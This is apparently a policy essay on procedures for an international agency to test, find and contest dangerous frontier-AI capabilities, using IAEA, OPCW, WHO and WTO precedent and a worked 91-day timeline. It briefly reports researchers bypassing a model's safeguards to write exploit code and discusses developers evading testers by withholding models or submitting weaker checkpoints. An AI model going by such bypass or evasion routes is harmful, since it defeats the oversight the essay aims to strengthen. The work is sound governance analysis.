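A developer whose reply fails can ask its government to take the dispute to the agency's other members, whose diplomats would then vote on what a model can do. This is a poor way to settle a technical question, but few governments would let a secretariat make the final decision when they could lose an industry or end up in a confrontation with a rival. In existing organisations, courts play almost no part in such disputes, and members' powers over a finding vary widely. Much depends on whether the finding's supporters or its opponents have to collect the votes.

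### How the IAEA's board judged Iran

Under the IAEA's statute, the board must inform the UN Security Council and General Assembly if it finds a state in non-compliance. Neither the statute nor the safeguards agreements define non-compliance. Carlson (2022) takes it to mean a breach that defeats the purpose of the agreement. He finds it surprising that governments had no accepted definition after six cases.

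Carlson also explains that the board can act when the agency merely cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted, because the negotiators of the model safeguards agreement thought inspectors would rarely be able to prove that a state had diverted any.

In June 2025 the board used both grounds against Iran. It had asked the director-general, Rafael Grossi, for a comprehensive report, which he sent on 31 May. The staff concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at three places, which had been part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. They could not tell whether the material had been used up, mixed with declared stocks or hidden.

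Iran answered three days later in a note, IAEA's *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), which the agency sent to every member. Iran objected that the report relied on documents and photographs from Israel, and argued that the board had closed the historical questions in 2015 and that sabotage had probably contaminated the sites. It also complained that the staff had made new claims without first putting them to Iran, including one about uranium hexafluoride cylinders at Varamin.

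Other governments should have taken the last complaint most seriously, because they could have checked it against the agency's letters to Iran. If it was true, Iran had lost its right of reply on those points. In its resolution nine days later, the board noted the "numerous opportunities" Iran had received since 2019, but it did not address the specific claims.

Russia's ambassador had defended Iran along similar lines in March. In *Statement by Permanent Representative of the Russian Federation*, Ulyanov (2025) called an earlier report artificially alarmist and objected to Grossi's "serious concern" about Iran's enrichment. He argued that the agency's job was to verify, not to make political judgments. Russia was protecting a partner, but an AI secretariat could avoid this particular complaint by leaving words like "concern" to governments.

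The board voted on 12 June on a resolution that the United States, Britain, France and Germany had proposed. Nineteen members supported it, Russia, China and Burkina Faso opposed it, and 11 members abstained, according to a Reuters story on MyJoyOnline. DW reported that the other two did not vote.

The text published by the IAEA shows that the board found Iran in non-compliance but put off deciding when to report it to the Security Council. Carlson reads the statute as requiring the board to report once it has made such a finding. The board evidently thought it could at least choose the date, and it waited almost 15 months.

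### What happened after the vote

Iran called the resolution political and announced a new enrichment site. The next day Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities (Geo News, *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral*, 2026), and the United States joined the attack nine days later. The vote cannot be called the cause of the war, because the board had not authorised force and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, said he had ordered the operation months earlier.

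Still, the agency knew much less than before. Iran suspended cooperation in late June because the agency had not condemned the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). Inspectors could no longer visit the bombed sites or check a stockpile of 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, as ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026) explains.

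In June 2026 the board repeated its finding by 21 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions, but again deferred reporting Iran to the Security Council. That resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), gave more weight to the lack of access than to the old uranium traces. The board referred Iran to the Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions. Iran's ambassador told the board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", according to Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

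Eight days later, Russia and China vetoed an extension for the experts who monitored UN sanctions on Iran, although 11 of the Security Council's 15 members had voted for it, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The veto suggested that the referral might achieve little. The council discussed the referral in October, but Russia disputed the meeting's legality, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from PressTV, an Iranian state outlet.

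The board had last reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and that December the Council, including Russia and China, voted unanimously for sanctions. The procedure was the same in 2026, but relations between the great powers had changed. An AI agency that relied on the Council to act on its findings would have the same problem with any American or Chinese model, because either country could veto action.

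### Majorities at the OPCW

The OPCW's Executive Council can stop a challenge inspection, but only with great difficulty. Within 12 hours of receiving the request, three-quarters of all its members, or 31 of 41, must decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, so an accused government would have to persuade 31 others.

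For accusations about Syria, the states that want action have to win the votes. After joint UN and OPCW investigators blamed the Syrian government for the attack on Khan Shaykhun, Russia blocked the renewal of their mandate in the Security Council in November 2017. The Trench's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* describes how France and its partners responded by taking the matter to the conference of all OPCW members, where no state has a veto. In June 2018 the conference voted 82 to 24 to have the OPCW's own staff identify the attackers.

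The staff's first accusation, in April 2020, went to the Executive Council, where a decision of substance needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28. The resolution against Syria got 29, one more than it needed, although only 3 members voted against it. The other 9 abstained. The council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons it still had and the places where it had made and stored those used in the attacks.

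Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the conference voted 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend Syria's rights to vote and hold office in the organisation. The conference also requires a two-thirds majority, but counts only members who vote for or against, so 87 out of 102 was easily enough. If abstentions had counted, as they do in the council, the proposal would have needed 91 votes and failed.

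In these votes, diplomats decided what their organisation would do about findings that its staff had already published. The votes were not appeals in the ordinary sense, because nobody asked the conference to re-examine the chemistry or the flight paths, a task for which diplomats would have been poorly suited. The process was also slow, since the suspension came four years after the attacks.

### Recourse against a WHO declaration

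A state has less recourse at the WHO, where members do not vote on an emergency declaration. If a state thinks a declaration broke the International Health Regulations, its dispute with the WHO goes to the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of all member states. The regulations provide no court or arbitrator for disputes between a state and the WHO.

The Assembly normally meets in May. Tedros declared the first mpox emergency in July 2022 and ended it on 11 May 2023, ten days before the next regular session opened. Unless members had called a special session, the Assembly would not have heard a government's objection until after the emergency was over, even if the government had objected on the first day.

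The regulations also limit the harm from a mistaken declaration by making the recommendations that come with it temporary. These lapse after three months unless the director-general extends them, and they cannot continue beyond the second Assembly after the declaration. This puts the burden on whoever wants to keep the measures. An AI treaty could apply the same rule to restrictions on a model, but not to the finding itself, because a model that can attack a power grid will still be able to do so three months later.

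### Who has to collect the votes

Suppose an AI agency has a 35-member board, as the IAEA does, and 20 members oppose a finding while 15 support it. The finding fails if it needs a majority to take effect. But if rejecting it requires two-thirds of the members, the opponents need 24 votes, and the finding stands.

The table below shows the results of this invented vote and of the real vote on Iran in June 2025 under several rules. In the Iran vote, 19 members voted in favour, 3 voted against and 13 did neither.

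| Rule | Invented vote: 15 for, 20 against | Iran vote: 19 for, 3 against |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a majority of those voting (the IAEA's rule) | Fails | Passes |
| Needs a majority of all members (18) | Fails | Passes by one vote |
| Needs two-thirds of all members (24) | Fails | Fails |
| Needs consensus | Fails | Fails |
| Stands unless a majority of all members (18) reject it | Falls | Stands |
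| Stands unless two-thirds of all members (24) reject it | Stands | Stands |

Which side has to collect the votes matters when the treaty requires more than a simple majority or when many members would rather not take sides. It makes no difference if every member votes and a simple majority decides. But many members often abstain. About a third of the IAEA's board abstained on Iran in 2025, and a quarter of those present did so when the OPCW suspended Syria. Even the referral of September 2026, which received 23 votes, would have failed by one vote under a rule of two-thirds of all members.

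Governments abstain for many reasons, such as trade with the accused state or a wish to stay out of other countries' quarrels, and most of these are unrelated to the evidence. Every abstention counts against a finding that needs the support of a fixed share of all members, but helps to preserve one that stands unless opponents collect the votes to overturn it.

The Security Council reversed the usual default for its sanctions on Iran. When it lifted them under the 2015 nuclear deal, it agreed that they would return automatically if a party to the deal reported significant non-performance, unless the council voted within 30 days to keep them lifted. Russia and China, which could veto new sanctions, could not veto the return of the old ones. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" process in August 2025.

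The council then rejected a proposal to keep the sanctions lifted (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). A second attempt to extend the relief also failed, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*). In the view of the three European governments, the sanctions were back in force by the end of September.

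Russia and China deny that the Europeans were entitled to start the process, and in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations, Russia maintained that the sanctions committee had ceased to exist in 2015. The veto of September 2026 exposed another weakness. The sanctions could return without a vote, but the experts who monitored them needed a new mandate, which could be vetoed under the ordinary rule.

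Something similar happened at the World Trade Organization. Its members adopt a ruling automatically unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The United States could not stop rulings it disliked, but it blocked the appointment of appeal judges, which required consensus. As a result, the appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. An AI treaty that made findings hard to overturn would also need to protect the secretariat's budget and the appointment of reviewers.

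A reversed default also has a drawback. If overturning a finding takes 24 votes, 12 supporters can keep it in force even if the other 23 members know it is wrong. A powerful state with a dozen reliable allies could use this to preserve a mistaken finding against a rival's developer. The rule is safe only if scientists outside the original team have already had a chance to correct the finding.

### Why board findings stay out of arbitration

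The IAEA's model safeguards agreement provides for arbitration. If a state and the agency cannot settle a dispute about the agreement, either can ask for a tribunal of three. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two elect a chair. If a side has named nobody after 30 days, either party can ask the president of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) to appoint one. The tribunal's decision binds both sides.

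But paragraph 22 excludes from arbitration any dispute about a finding by the board that the agency cannot verify that there has been no diversion, or about the board's response to that finding. A state can still arbitrate over what the agreement requires of it.

The most likely reason is the kind of judgment the board makes. Arbitrators are good at deciding whether a clause obliges a state to hand over a plant's designs. But the board has to judge how much assurance the world needs about missing plutonium, which is a question of security, and governments would be unlikely to accept an answer from three lawyers. Carlson reports that the negotiators also wanted to preserve the powers the IAEA's statute already gave the board.

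Speed must also have mattered, because a tribunal could take a year and a state could build a weapon in that time. The board's power to demand urgent action during a dispute reflects the same concern.

The exclusion leaves some disputes for arbitrators. In 2021 Iran stopped giving the agency early design information about new nuclear facilities. The board maintains that Iran cannot drop this duty unilaterally, and Iran disagrees. This looks like a legal question that a tribunal could answer, but neither side seems to have asked for arbitration.

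An AI treaty could draw a similar line. A tribunal could decide whether the threshold for "unaided" attacks covers a model that asks a person for one password, because that depends on what the treaty means. The secretariat and its scientific reviewers would still decide whether the model can carry out the attack. When a dispute raises both questions, the tribunal should answer only the legal one and send the case back, and the finding should remain in effect in the meantime.

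### How judges review science

The International Court of Justice (ICJ) can hear disputes only between states, so a government cannot sue an international organisation there. But it can sometimes ask the court to review an organisation's decision. The council of the International Civil Aviation Organization, a body of 36 states, decides disputes under the main aviation treaty, and the loser can appeal to the ICJ. In May 2025 the council ruled against Russia over the shooting down of flight MH17, in a case that Australia and the Netherlands had started in 2022. Russia appealed that September. The ICJ can also advise an organisation on a legal question, but its advice is not binding.

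If a court did have to review a capability finding, the ICJ's 2014 judgment on whaling in the Antarctic would be the best guide to its approach. The whaling convention lets governments authorise the killing of whales "for purposes of scientific research". Japan used this exception for a programme that planned to kill about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks each season. Australia argued that the research was a cover for commercial whaling.

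The judges declined to settle arguments about scientific policy. They asked whether the programme's design and conduct were "reasonable in relation to achieving its stated objectives". This standard is stricter than asking whether Japan had followed its own procedure or acted in good faith, but less strict than asking whether the judges would have designed the research differently.

The court held by 12 votes to 4 that Japan had failed this test, mainly because of gaps that a careful outsider could see. Japan had not properly explained its sample sizes or seriously considered whether it could kill fewer whales. It had caught no humpbacks and only 18 fin whales over seven seasons, yet it had not changed the programme's objectives. It had killed about 3,600 minke whales but could point to only two peer-reviewed papers, which used data from nine of those whales.

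Judges could look for similar gaps in an AI agency's work. The table below applies three standards of review to a hypothetical staff finding that the invented model, which solved 108 of 200 tasks, more likely than not has the ability.

| Standard of review | What the court asks | What would happen to the finding |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure only | Did the staff follow their own rules? | It stands, even if the tasks were badly chosen |
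| Reasonableness, as in the whaling case | Do the tasks, the testing and the conclusion fit the question? | It stands if the staff can justify their choices. It falls if, for example, they had planned 500 tasks and cannot explain why they stopped at 200 |
| Fresh decision | Do the judges think that the model has the ability? | It depends on which experts the judges believe |

The middle standard is the most sensible for a court, as it is for a scientific panel. The WTO's appeal judges took a similar view in 2008, in a dispute about hormones in beef. They ruled that a panel reviewing a government's risk assessment should decide whether coherent reasoning and respectable scientific evidence support the assessment, not whether the assessment is correct.

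Even with a reasonable standard, a court must be able to act in time. Australia sued in May 2010 and got its judgment in March 2014. An AI developer might release a dozen models in four years, so a ruling on one of them would mainly guide later cases.

### A draft agreement on superintelligence

The most detailed proposal to give political organs power over AI is a draft treaty of November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of AI far more capable than people. The treaty would ban training above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require monitoring of training above 10²². Scher and colleagues would have preferred limits based on what a model can do, but they note that nobody can reliably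 predict a model's capabilities before training.

In Scher and colleagues' proposal, a technical body with its own director-general would carry out most of the work. If it saw "worrisome" capabilities during a monitored training run, it could order a pause until it considered the run safe. This comes close to a capability finding with automatic consequences. The proposal sets no standard of proof and gives the developer no right of reply before the pause, though the lack of a reply is understandable in an emergency.

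In Scher and colleagues' proposal, the technical body sits under an Executive Council that at first has only two members, the United States and China. The council appoints the director-general and can recall them. New decisions require consensus, and each member can veto what the technical body decides. Either government could therefore cancel a pause on a training run by one of its own companies. To let the technical body act quickly, the proposal allows the director-general to tighten some of the limits immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it.

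The United States and China might refuse any arrangement that did not give them vetoes. Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement could work without both countries, and neither would like to be outvoted on its own security. But the vetoes reverse the OPCW's rule on challenge inspections, under which an inspection goes ahead unless 31 of 41 council members vote to stop it. Under the draft, either country could block an inspection of its own data centres by withholding consent. Once the council had approved an inspection, however, the host country would have to give access within 24 hours.

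The draft sets short deadlines for disputes. A government that suspects another of breaking the agreement notifies that government, which must acknowledge the message within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. Scher and colleagues took this procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for clarification, and they suspect that even five may be too long. If the clarification does not settle the matter, the council can ask the technical body for more documents, hold closed technical sessions and order remedies. The draft does not provide for a court or arbitration.

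The deadlines bind only the accused state. The article on disputes sets no deadline for the council's decision and does not require a member to stand aside from its own case. If China accused the United States of a secret training run, the United States would have to reply within five days, but could then block a decision indefinitely.

A deadlock would be dangerous because the draft would then allow any member with "credible evidence" of a forbidden project to take protective action, including cyberattacks and military strikes on AI hardware. Scher and colleagues describe force as a last resort and want members to try sanctions first unless time is short. They hope the short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling. The council would review an attack afterwards, but an attacker on the council could veto any criticism of itself.

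Scher and colleagues cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent. If a treaty permits force on the basis of credible evidence, a member would most obviously cite a secretariat's finding. "Reasonable grounds" would then be a reckless standard of proof for that finding, because the member could act on it without waiting for anyone else's decision.

### Consent against shielding

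Voting on findings would give governments some responsibility for them. It would also let governments restrain a secretariat that quietly lowered a threshold, applied a standard of proof other than the treaty's, or otherwise stretched its mandate. Governments wrote the treaty, so they have a good claim to say what they meant by it. The IAEA board's votes on Iran at least show that a finding can gain support over time. Votes in favour rose from 19 to 21 and then 23, although the board's membership and Iran's conduct also changed.

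The same votes show how predictable political organs can be. The same four Western governments sponsored the resolutions of June 2025 and September 2026, and Russia and China opposed all three. An observer could have guessed how these six governments would vote without reading the technical reports. A board that had to approve findings about AI would probably split the same way whenever the model was American or Chinese.

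Shielding is harder to prove when a board does nothing. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny quantity of uranium, and the IAEA later looked into undeclared nuclear work in Egypt. The board considered both breaches very serious but did not find either country in non-compliance. Carlson points to poor training and weak national oversight in both cases, and thinks a board may reasonably decide that such failures had nothing to do with weapons. South Korea also cooperated far better than Iran. But South Korea and Egypt were both close partners of the United States. Because there is no agreed definition of non-compliance, outsiders cannot tell whether the board would have been as forgiving to a US adversary.

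An AI treaty could reduce both problems by having its board vote separately on the finding and the response. The finding would stand unless two-thirds of the members rejected it, which they could do only if it broke the treaty's rules. The response would need a simple majority. A government that accepted the finding but thought a ban on the model excessive could vote against the ban without disputing the staff's tests.

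Neither the assessed state nor a state that asked for the test should vote on the finding, as with the OPCW's challenge inspections. Members who vote to reject a finding should have to explain why in public. The UN General Assembly now debates every Security Council veto, and it discussed Russia and China's veto on the Iran experts two weeks after they cast it, as Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026) reports. Such a debate cannot reverse a veto, but a government that could not name a fault in a capability finding would at least have to reject it in public.

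Making findings hard to overturn would also protect findings that are wrongly reassuring. If the staff reported that they had not found a dangerous ability, and 20 governments suspected that they had not looked hard enough, those governments would still be four votes short of overturning the finding. A smaller group, perhaps 12 of the 35, should therefore be able to order a new test by another laboratory. The group could not change the finding itself, so misusing this power would at worst waste some of the agency's money and time.

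## A full procedure worked through, with deadlines and interim measures

The four checks take time, and a developer may replace its model before an agency has finished them all. No treaty contains a complete procedure, so the one below is an illustration. It follows the invented model that solved 46% of its tasks and then 54%, against a threshold of 50%. The example assumes that the threshold concerns attacks on computer networks, the developer puts the model on sale on day 0, and the treaty guarantees the agency access. Most of the deadlines are adapted from existing rules, and drafters could reasonably choose others.

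| Day | Step | Existing rule it borrows from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The staff seal a copy of the model and start testing | IAEA: in urgent cases, access first and the state's explanation afterwards |
| 10 | First run ends. The director-general tells the board that the staff can't rule out the ability | Anthropic's "cannot rule out" precaution for Claude Opus 4 |
| 40 | Second run ends | None |
| 42 | Draft finding and questions go to the state and the developer. A second laboratory starts a blind re-test | OPCW: written preliminary findings, and at least two laboratories |
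| 44 | Provisional finding. The board votes on interim measures | WHO: 48 hours to consult the state. IAEA: urgent action during a dispute |
| 52 | Replies due | OPCW: about ten days to comment on a draft. WTO: companies answer for themselves |
| 63 | Re-test ends | OPCW: unlabelled controls and blanks |
| 70 | Reasoned finding, with the replies attached | OPCW: the state's comments annexed to the report |
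| 77 | Last day to appeal | None |
| 91 | The board votes on the finding and the response | OPCW: a large majority needed to stop a challenge inspection |

### The invented model's ninety-one days

Before the first run, the staff check their set-up against the developer's public reference results. The first run leaves about a 13% chance that the model's true success rate is above the threshold, so they keep testing. The second run, with 108 successes in 200 tasks, raises the chance to 87%.

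On day 42 the government and the developer receive the same draft, with the marking of every task and a numbered list of questions. They might try to gain time by objecting to the second laboratory. The OPCW has a rule against using objections to inspectors in this way. A state may object to an inspector at any time, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days, and a state that has been notified of an inspection can't have anyone removed from the inspection team. An AI agency could likewise invite objections to the laboratories on its roster every year and refuse any made after it has sent a draft.

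The developer replies that three of the successes were not real, because whoever built those tasks had left a password in a file. The staff read the transcripts and agree. The score falls to 105, or 52.5%, and the probability to about 76%. The developer also argues that simulated networks are easier to attack than real ones. The staff publish an answer to this but do not change the score. The government adds that the model's safeguards block most attacks, which is relevant to the response but not to the finding.

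Meanwhile the second laboratory runs its blind re-test on three models under code names. It uses 200 new tasks from a sealed reserve, because three weeks is too short to write that many good ones. An older model known to have the ability scores 70% and one known to lack it scores 12%, so the test can be used to distinguish models with the ability from those without it. The new model solves 110 tasks, or 55%. Based on this result alone, the probability that it has the ability is about 92%. An expert panel agrees that a reasonable specialist could draw the staff's conclusion. On day 70 the staff publish a finding that the model more likely than not has the ability.

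The government appeals, arguing that the treaty's threshold was meant to cover only defended networks. Fourteen of the board's 35 members vote to reject the finding, ten short of the two-thirds needed, so the finding stands. In a separate vote, a majority keeps the model off the market until outside testers fail to bypass its safeguards.

### How fast developers replace their models

Recent releases suggest that 91 days is too long. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. iClarified's *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) dates Fable 5.1 to 1 September, and Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations. Rojas (2026), in *OpenAI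 launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*, dates its successor to 17 November.

The dates in the last two columns assume that an agency had started testing each model on its release date.

| Model | Released | Successor | Days between | Reasoned finding (day 70) | Board vote (day 91) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 1 September | 84 | 18 August | 8 September |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 September | 9 November | 69 | 10 November | 1 December |
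| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | 17 November | 75 | 12 November | 3 December |

In all three cases, the board would have voted on a model the developer had already superseded. The reasoned finding on Fable 5.1 would have come out one day after Fable 5.2.

A finding of danger keeps much of its value after a successor is released. The successor usually has its predecessor's abilities and some more, so the staff have good reason to expect the same danger from it. A report that the staff did not find an ability loses most of its value with the next release, because the new model may have that ability.

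Testing takes 40 of the 91 days, drafting two, the re-test 21, the reasoned finding seven and the appeal 21. The right of reply adds no time because its ten days fall within the re-test. If the second laboratory instead started on day 10, as soon as the first score came out close to the threshold, the procedure would take 80 days, but the agency would pay for many re-tests of models that turned out to be well below the threshold.

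Starting before the release would help more. CyberScoop reports that a White House executive order created a voluntary framework under which companies share frontier models with the US government up to 30 days before release. With a 30-day head start, an international agency would issue its provisional finding 14 days after the release, its reasoned finding 40 days after and its final result 61 days after. Every date in the table would then fall before the successor's release. The staff would need the model 44 days before its release to have even a provisional finding ready that day.

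An agency that relied on public announcements would have little chance of finishing the procedure before a model was open to everyone. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced Google's new model on 30 September, and Kavukcuoglu reported 13 days later that it was open to everyone. That is enough time for the first run and little else.

### Findings that take effect at once

A provisional finding is a statement about the model that takes effect immediately but remains open to reply and review. An interim measure is an action governments take on the model while the dispute continues, such as suspending sales or blocking certain requests.

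The closest nuclear precedent is the IAEA board's power to demand urgent action under paragraph 18 of INFCIRC/153. The board can use this power "irrespective of whether procedures for the settlement of a dispute have been invoked", so a state can't use arbitration to put off an inspection.

But the action has to serve verification. The board can use the paragraph to demand access to a building, though using it to close a reactor while arbitrators deliberate would be hard to justify. An AI treaty with the same wording would let the board demand that a developer preserve a checkpoint or admit the testers. Suspending sales is a bigger step and would need its own clause, which could be modeled on food-safety law. A World Trade Organization agreement lets a government restrict a food provisionally when the scientific evidence is insufficient, provided that it seeks better evidence and reviews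 the measure within a reasonable time.

The parties could argue over what "reasonable time" means, so a fixed number of days would be better. The interim measure could lapse after 30 days unless the staff had published their reasoned finding. In the example, the measure starts on day 44 and would lapse on day 74, which leaves the staff four days to spare. Each day that the developer was late with a reply or a document would extend the deadline by a day. Otherwise, the developer could stall until the measure lapsed.

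### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The United States has already shown how an interim measure can go wrong. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by lawyers at Greenberg Traurig, calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

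According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence. The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code exploiting one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. The government lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic had added a filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often.

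These tests come from a company defending its own product. If the results are right, customers worldwide lost a model for 18 days because of something attackers could already do with other models. A written statement of reasons on 12 June would have let Anthropic, and anyone else with access to those models, make the comparison within a day or two.

There is still an argument for acting first, which Loveless sets out in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this argument, when officials believe that foreigners could unlock dangerous abilities, a fast, sweeping suspension is the conservative choice and the technical merits can wait. Its strength depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

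### A rule for restricting early

The comparison of costs behind the standard of proof also works for interim measures, with the costs counted by the day. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Restricting a harmless model costs *C* a day, in lost sales and lost use, and leaving a dangerous one unrestricted costs *H* a day. Restricting is cheaper when

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

If *H* is nine times *C*, the board should restrict the model once the probability of danger exceeds 10%. The number of days doesn't affect this threshold because it multiplies *H* and *C* equally. *H* should include only the harm attackers couldn't do with other models, minus what defenders gain from using this one. For the technique the Amazon researchers reported, Anthropic's tests suggest *H* was close to zero.

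On day 10, the staff's estimate of the chance that the invented model is over the threshold passes 10%, reaching 13%. But a model that passes half the tasks may still fail against a defended network. If the staff think that only half of such models would succeed, and that none below the threshold would, the probability of danger is about 6.5% after the first run, and the board should wait. After the second run it is about 43%, and the board should act. The early decision therefore depends on a debatable judgment about how models would perform in the real world, which hardly affects the later decision.

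The board can also choose something milder than suspension. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, its filters passed risky requests to a weaker model in fewer than 5% of sessions. OpenAI kept GPT-6 Astra's strongest cyber abilities for a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios. Suppose that such filters cost 5% of *C* and prevent half the harm, and that *H* is again 9*C*. The expected daily costs, treating every model over the threshold as dangerous, are then:

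| Measure | After the first run (13%) | After the second run (87%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17*C* | 7.83*C* |
| Filters on risky requests | 0.63*C* | 3.92*C* |
| Full suspension | 0.87*C* | 0.13*C* |

Filters are the best choice after the first run, and suspension is the best choice after the second. With these figures, filters are best for any probability between about 1% and 17%. The board could therefore ask for filters on day 10, when the staff have no finding to issue, and keep suspension for day 44. Developers sometimes take the milder step without being asked. Anthropic was unsure of its judgment about Fable 5.1's biological abilities and released the model with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

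### What the rule leaves out

Some harm can't be counted by the day. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a later suspension achieves nothing. The choice then is between waiting *n* days for the procedure to finish, at a cost of *nC* if the model is harmless, and risking a single permanent loss *L* if it is dangerous. Waiting is cheaper when

*p* > *nC* / (*nC* + *L*)

From the provisional finding to the board's vote, *n* is 47. If *L* equals a thousand days of *C*, the board should delay publication at any probability above about 4.5%. The length of the procedure matters here, because that threshold would fall to about 1.4% if the agency could finish in 14 days, so a faster agency could be more cautious.

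Everyone involved also has a reason to exaggerate. A developer that persuades the board to double its estimate of *C* raises the threshold from 10% to 18%, while a rival's government that persuades it to double *H* lowers the threshold to about 5%. Auditors can roughly check *C* against the developer's accounts, but nobody can check *H* that way because it is an estimate of attacks that haven't happened. Governments should therefore fix the ratio of *C* to *H* for each kind of danger in the treaty, along with the standard of proof. The staff could still skew *p*, though later audits of stored models would show whether they did so regularly.

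Governments may also use a suspension to pursue aims other than safety. When the controls on Fable 5 ended, US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests, as Fortune (2026) reported. Such alignment could cover much more than software vulnerabilities. An AI treaty should require the board to state which danger an interim measure addresses and to end the measure once the developer has dealt with that danger.

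The formula adds up costs regardless of who bears them. The costs of a mistaken suspension fall on the developer and its customers, not on the governments that voted for it. Under INFCIRC/153, the IAEA reimburses a state for extraordinary expenses incurred at the agency's specific request, if the agency agreed to do so beforehand. Compensating a developer for weeks of lost sales would cost far more, and members might refuse to fund it. Even partial compensation would give them some reason to hesitate before voting for a suspension.

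### If the developer withholds the model

Now suppose the developer refuses on day 0 to hand over the model. Independent scientific review fails first, because a second laboratory can't repeat a test that nobody has run.

The rest of the procedure is shorter. The director-general reports the refusal on day 2, and the board demands access at once, as it could under paragraph 18. The developer has ten days to comply or explain. On day 14 the staff issue a finding that they can't verify whether the model has the ability, the counterpart of the IAEA's "not able to verify". The published reasons are thin but easy to check, because they only list what the staff asked for, when they asked and what the developer answered. The developer can reply at any time by handing over the model. An appeal also works better than usual, because diplomats can judge whether a company has supplied a file.

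The board still needs a value for *p* to decide on interim measures. If the staff found that a company's previous model had the ability, they can assume the new one probably has it too. For a company with no record, they would have to rely on how much computing power the company used and how the model performs for customers.

Even that may not be possible. Anthropic gave only approved partners access to Mythos 5.1 and didn't submit it to Britain's AISI. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the company had given similar American organisations access. An international agency in AISI's position could ask those organisations for their results. It couldn't repeat the tests, so it should attribute the results to the institution that produced them and not issue them as its own finding.

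A developer that hands over a weaker checkpoint is harder to deal with than one that refuses. Both laboratories would test the wrong version and agree with each other, making the finding look more reliable than it is. Scientific review would also miss the substitution. The best remaining hope is that an employee or a customer reads the published reasons and recognises that the company is using a stronger version.

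### If another state contests a finding of no danger

In the other variant, the staff stop after the first run. On day 12 they publish the score of 46% and report that they did not find the ability. A second government suspects that the staff gave up too early.

This time the right of reply is the first check to fail, because only the assessed state and the developer may reply, and both are pleased with the report. The second government has no right to see the transcripts or question the staff, so it has to rely on the published reasons. These are enough here, because they show that the 50% threshold lies well inside the margin of error and that the score was still rising when the computing budget ran out. If the staff had published only "46%, below the threshold", the government would have had no evidence to support its suspicion.

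It next needs 11 other members of the board to join it in ordering a new test. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a single state can demand a challenge inspection. The threshold is higher here because the members of an AI board would often include the home governments of rival developers, and any one of them could otherwise order test after test of a competitor's model. Contesting a report shouldn't in itself restrict the model, which removes much of the commercial incentive to contest one.

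The test would be much easier to arrange than a challenge inspection, of which an accused state may get only 12 hours' notice because people can move chemicals. The AI agency's staff sealed a copy of the model on day 0, so a new laboratory can open it at any time and test the same model. The agency should pay for the test, as the IAEA does when its inspectors ask for additional measurements.

Suppose the second government has its 12 signatures by day 26. The new laboratory finishes on day 47 and reports 55%. The staff send out a draft finding on day 49, and the assessed state and the developer can now reply to it. The reasoned finding follows on day 66, and any appeal ends on day 87.

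That is slightly faster than the original procedure, but the model has been on sale without restriction for at least 49 days. The staff could have prevented most of this by publishing their 13% estimate beside the score on day 12, because the board could then have asked for filters while the governments argued. Such reports should also have no deadline for challenges. Better prompts may reveal the ability a year later, when customers are still using the model and the developer has no reason to mention it.

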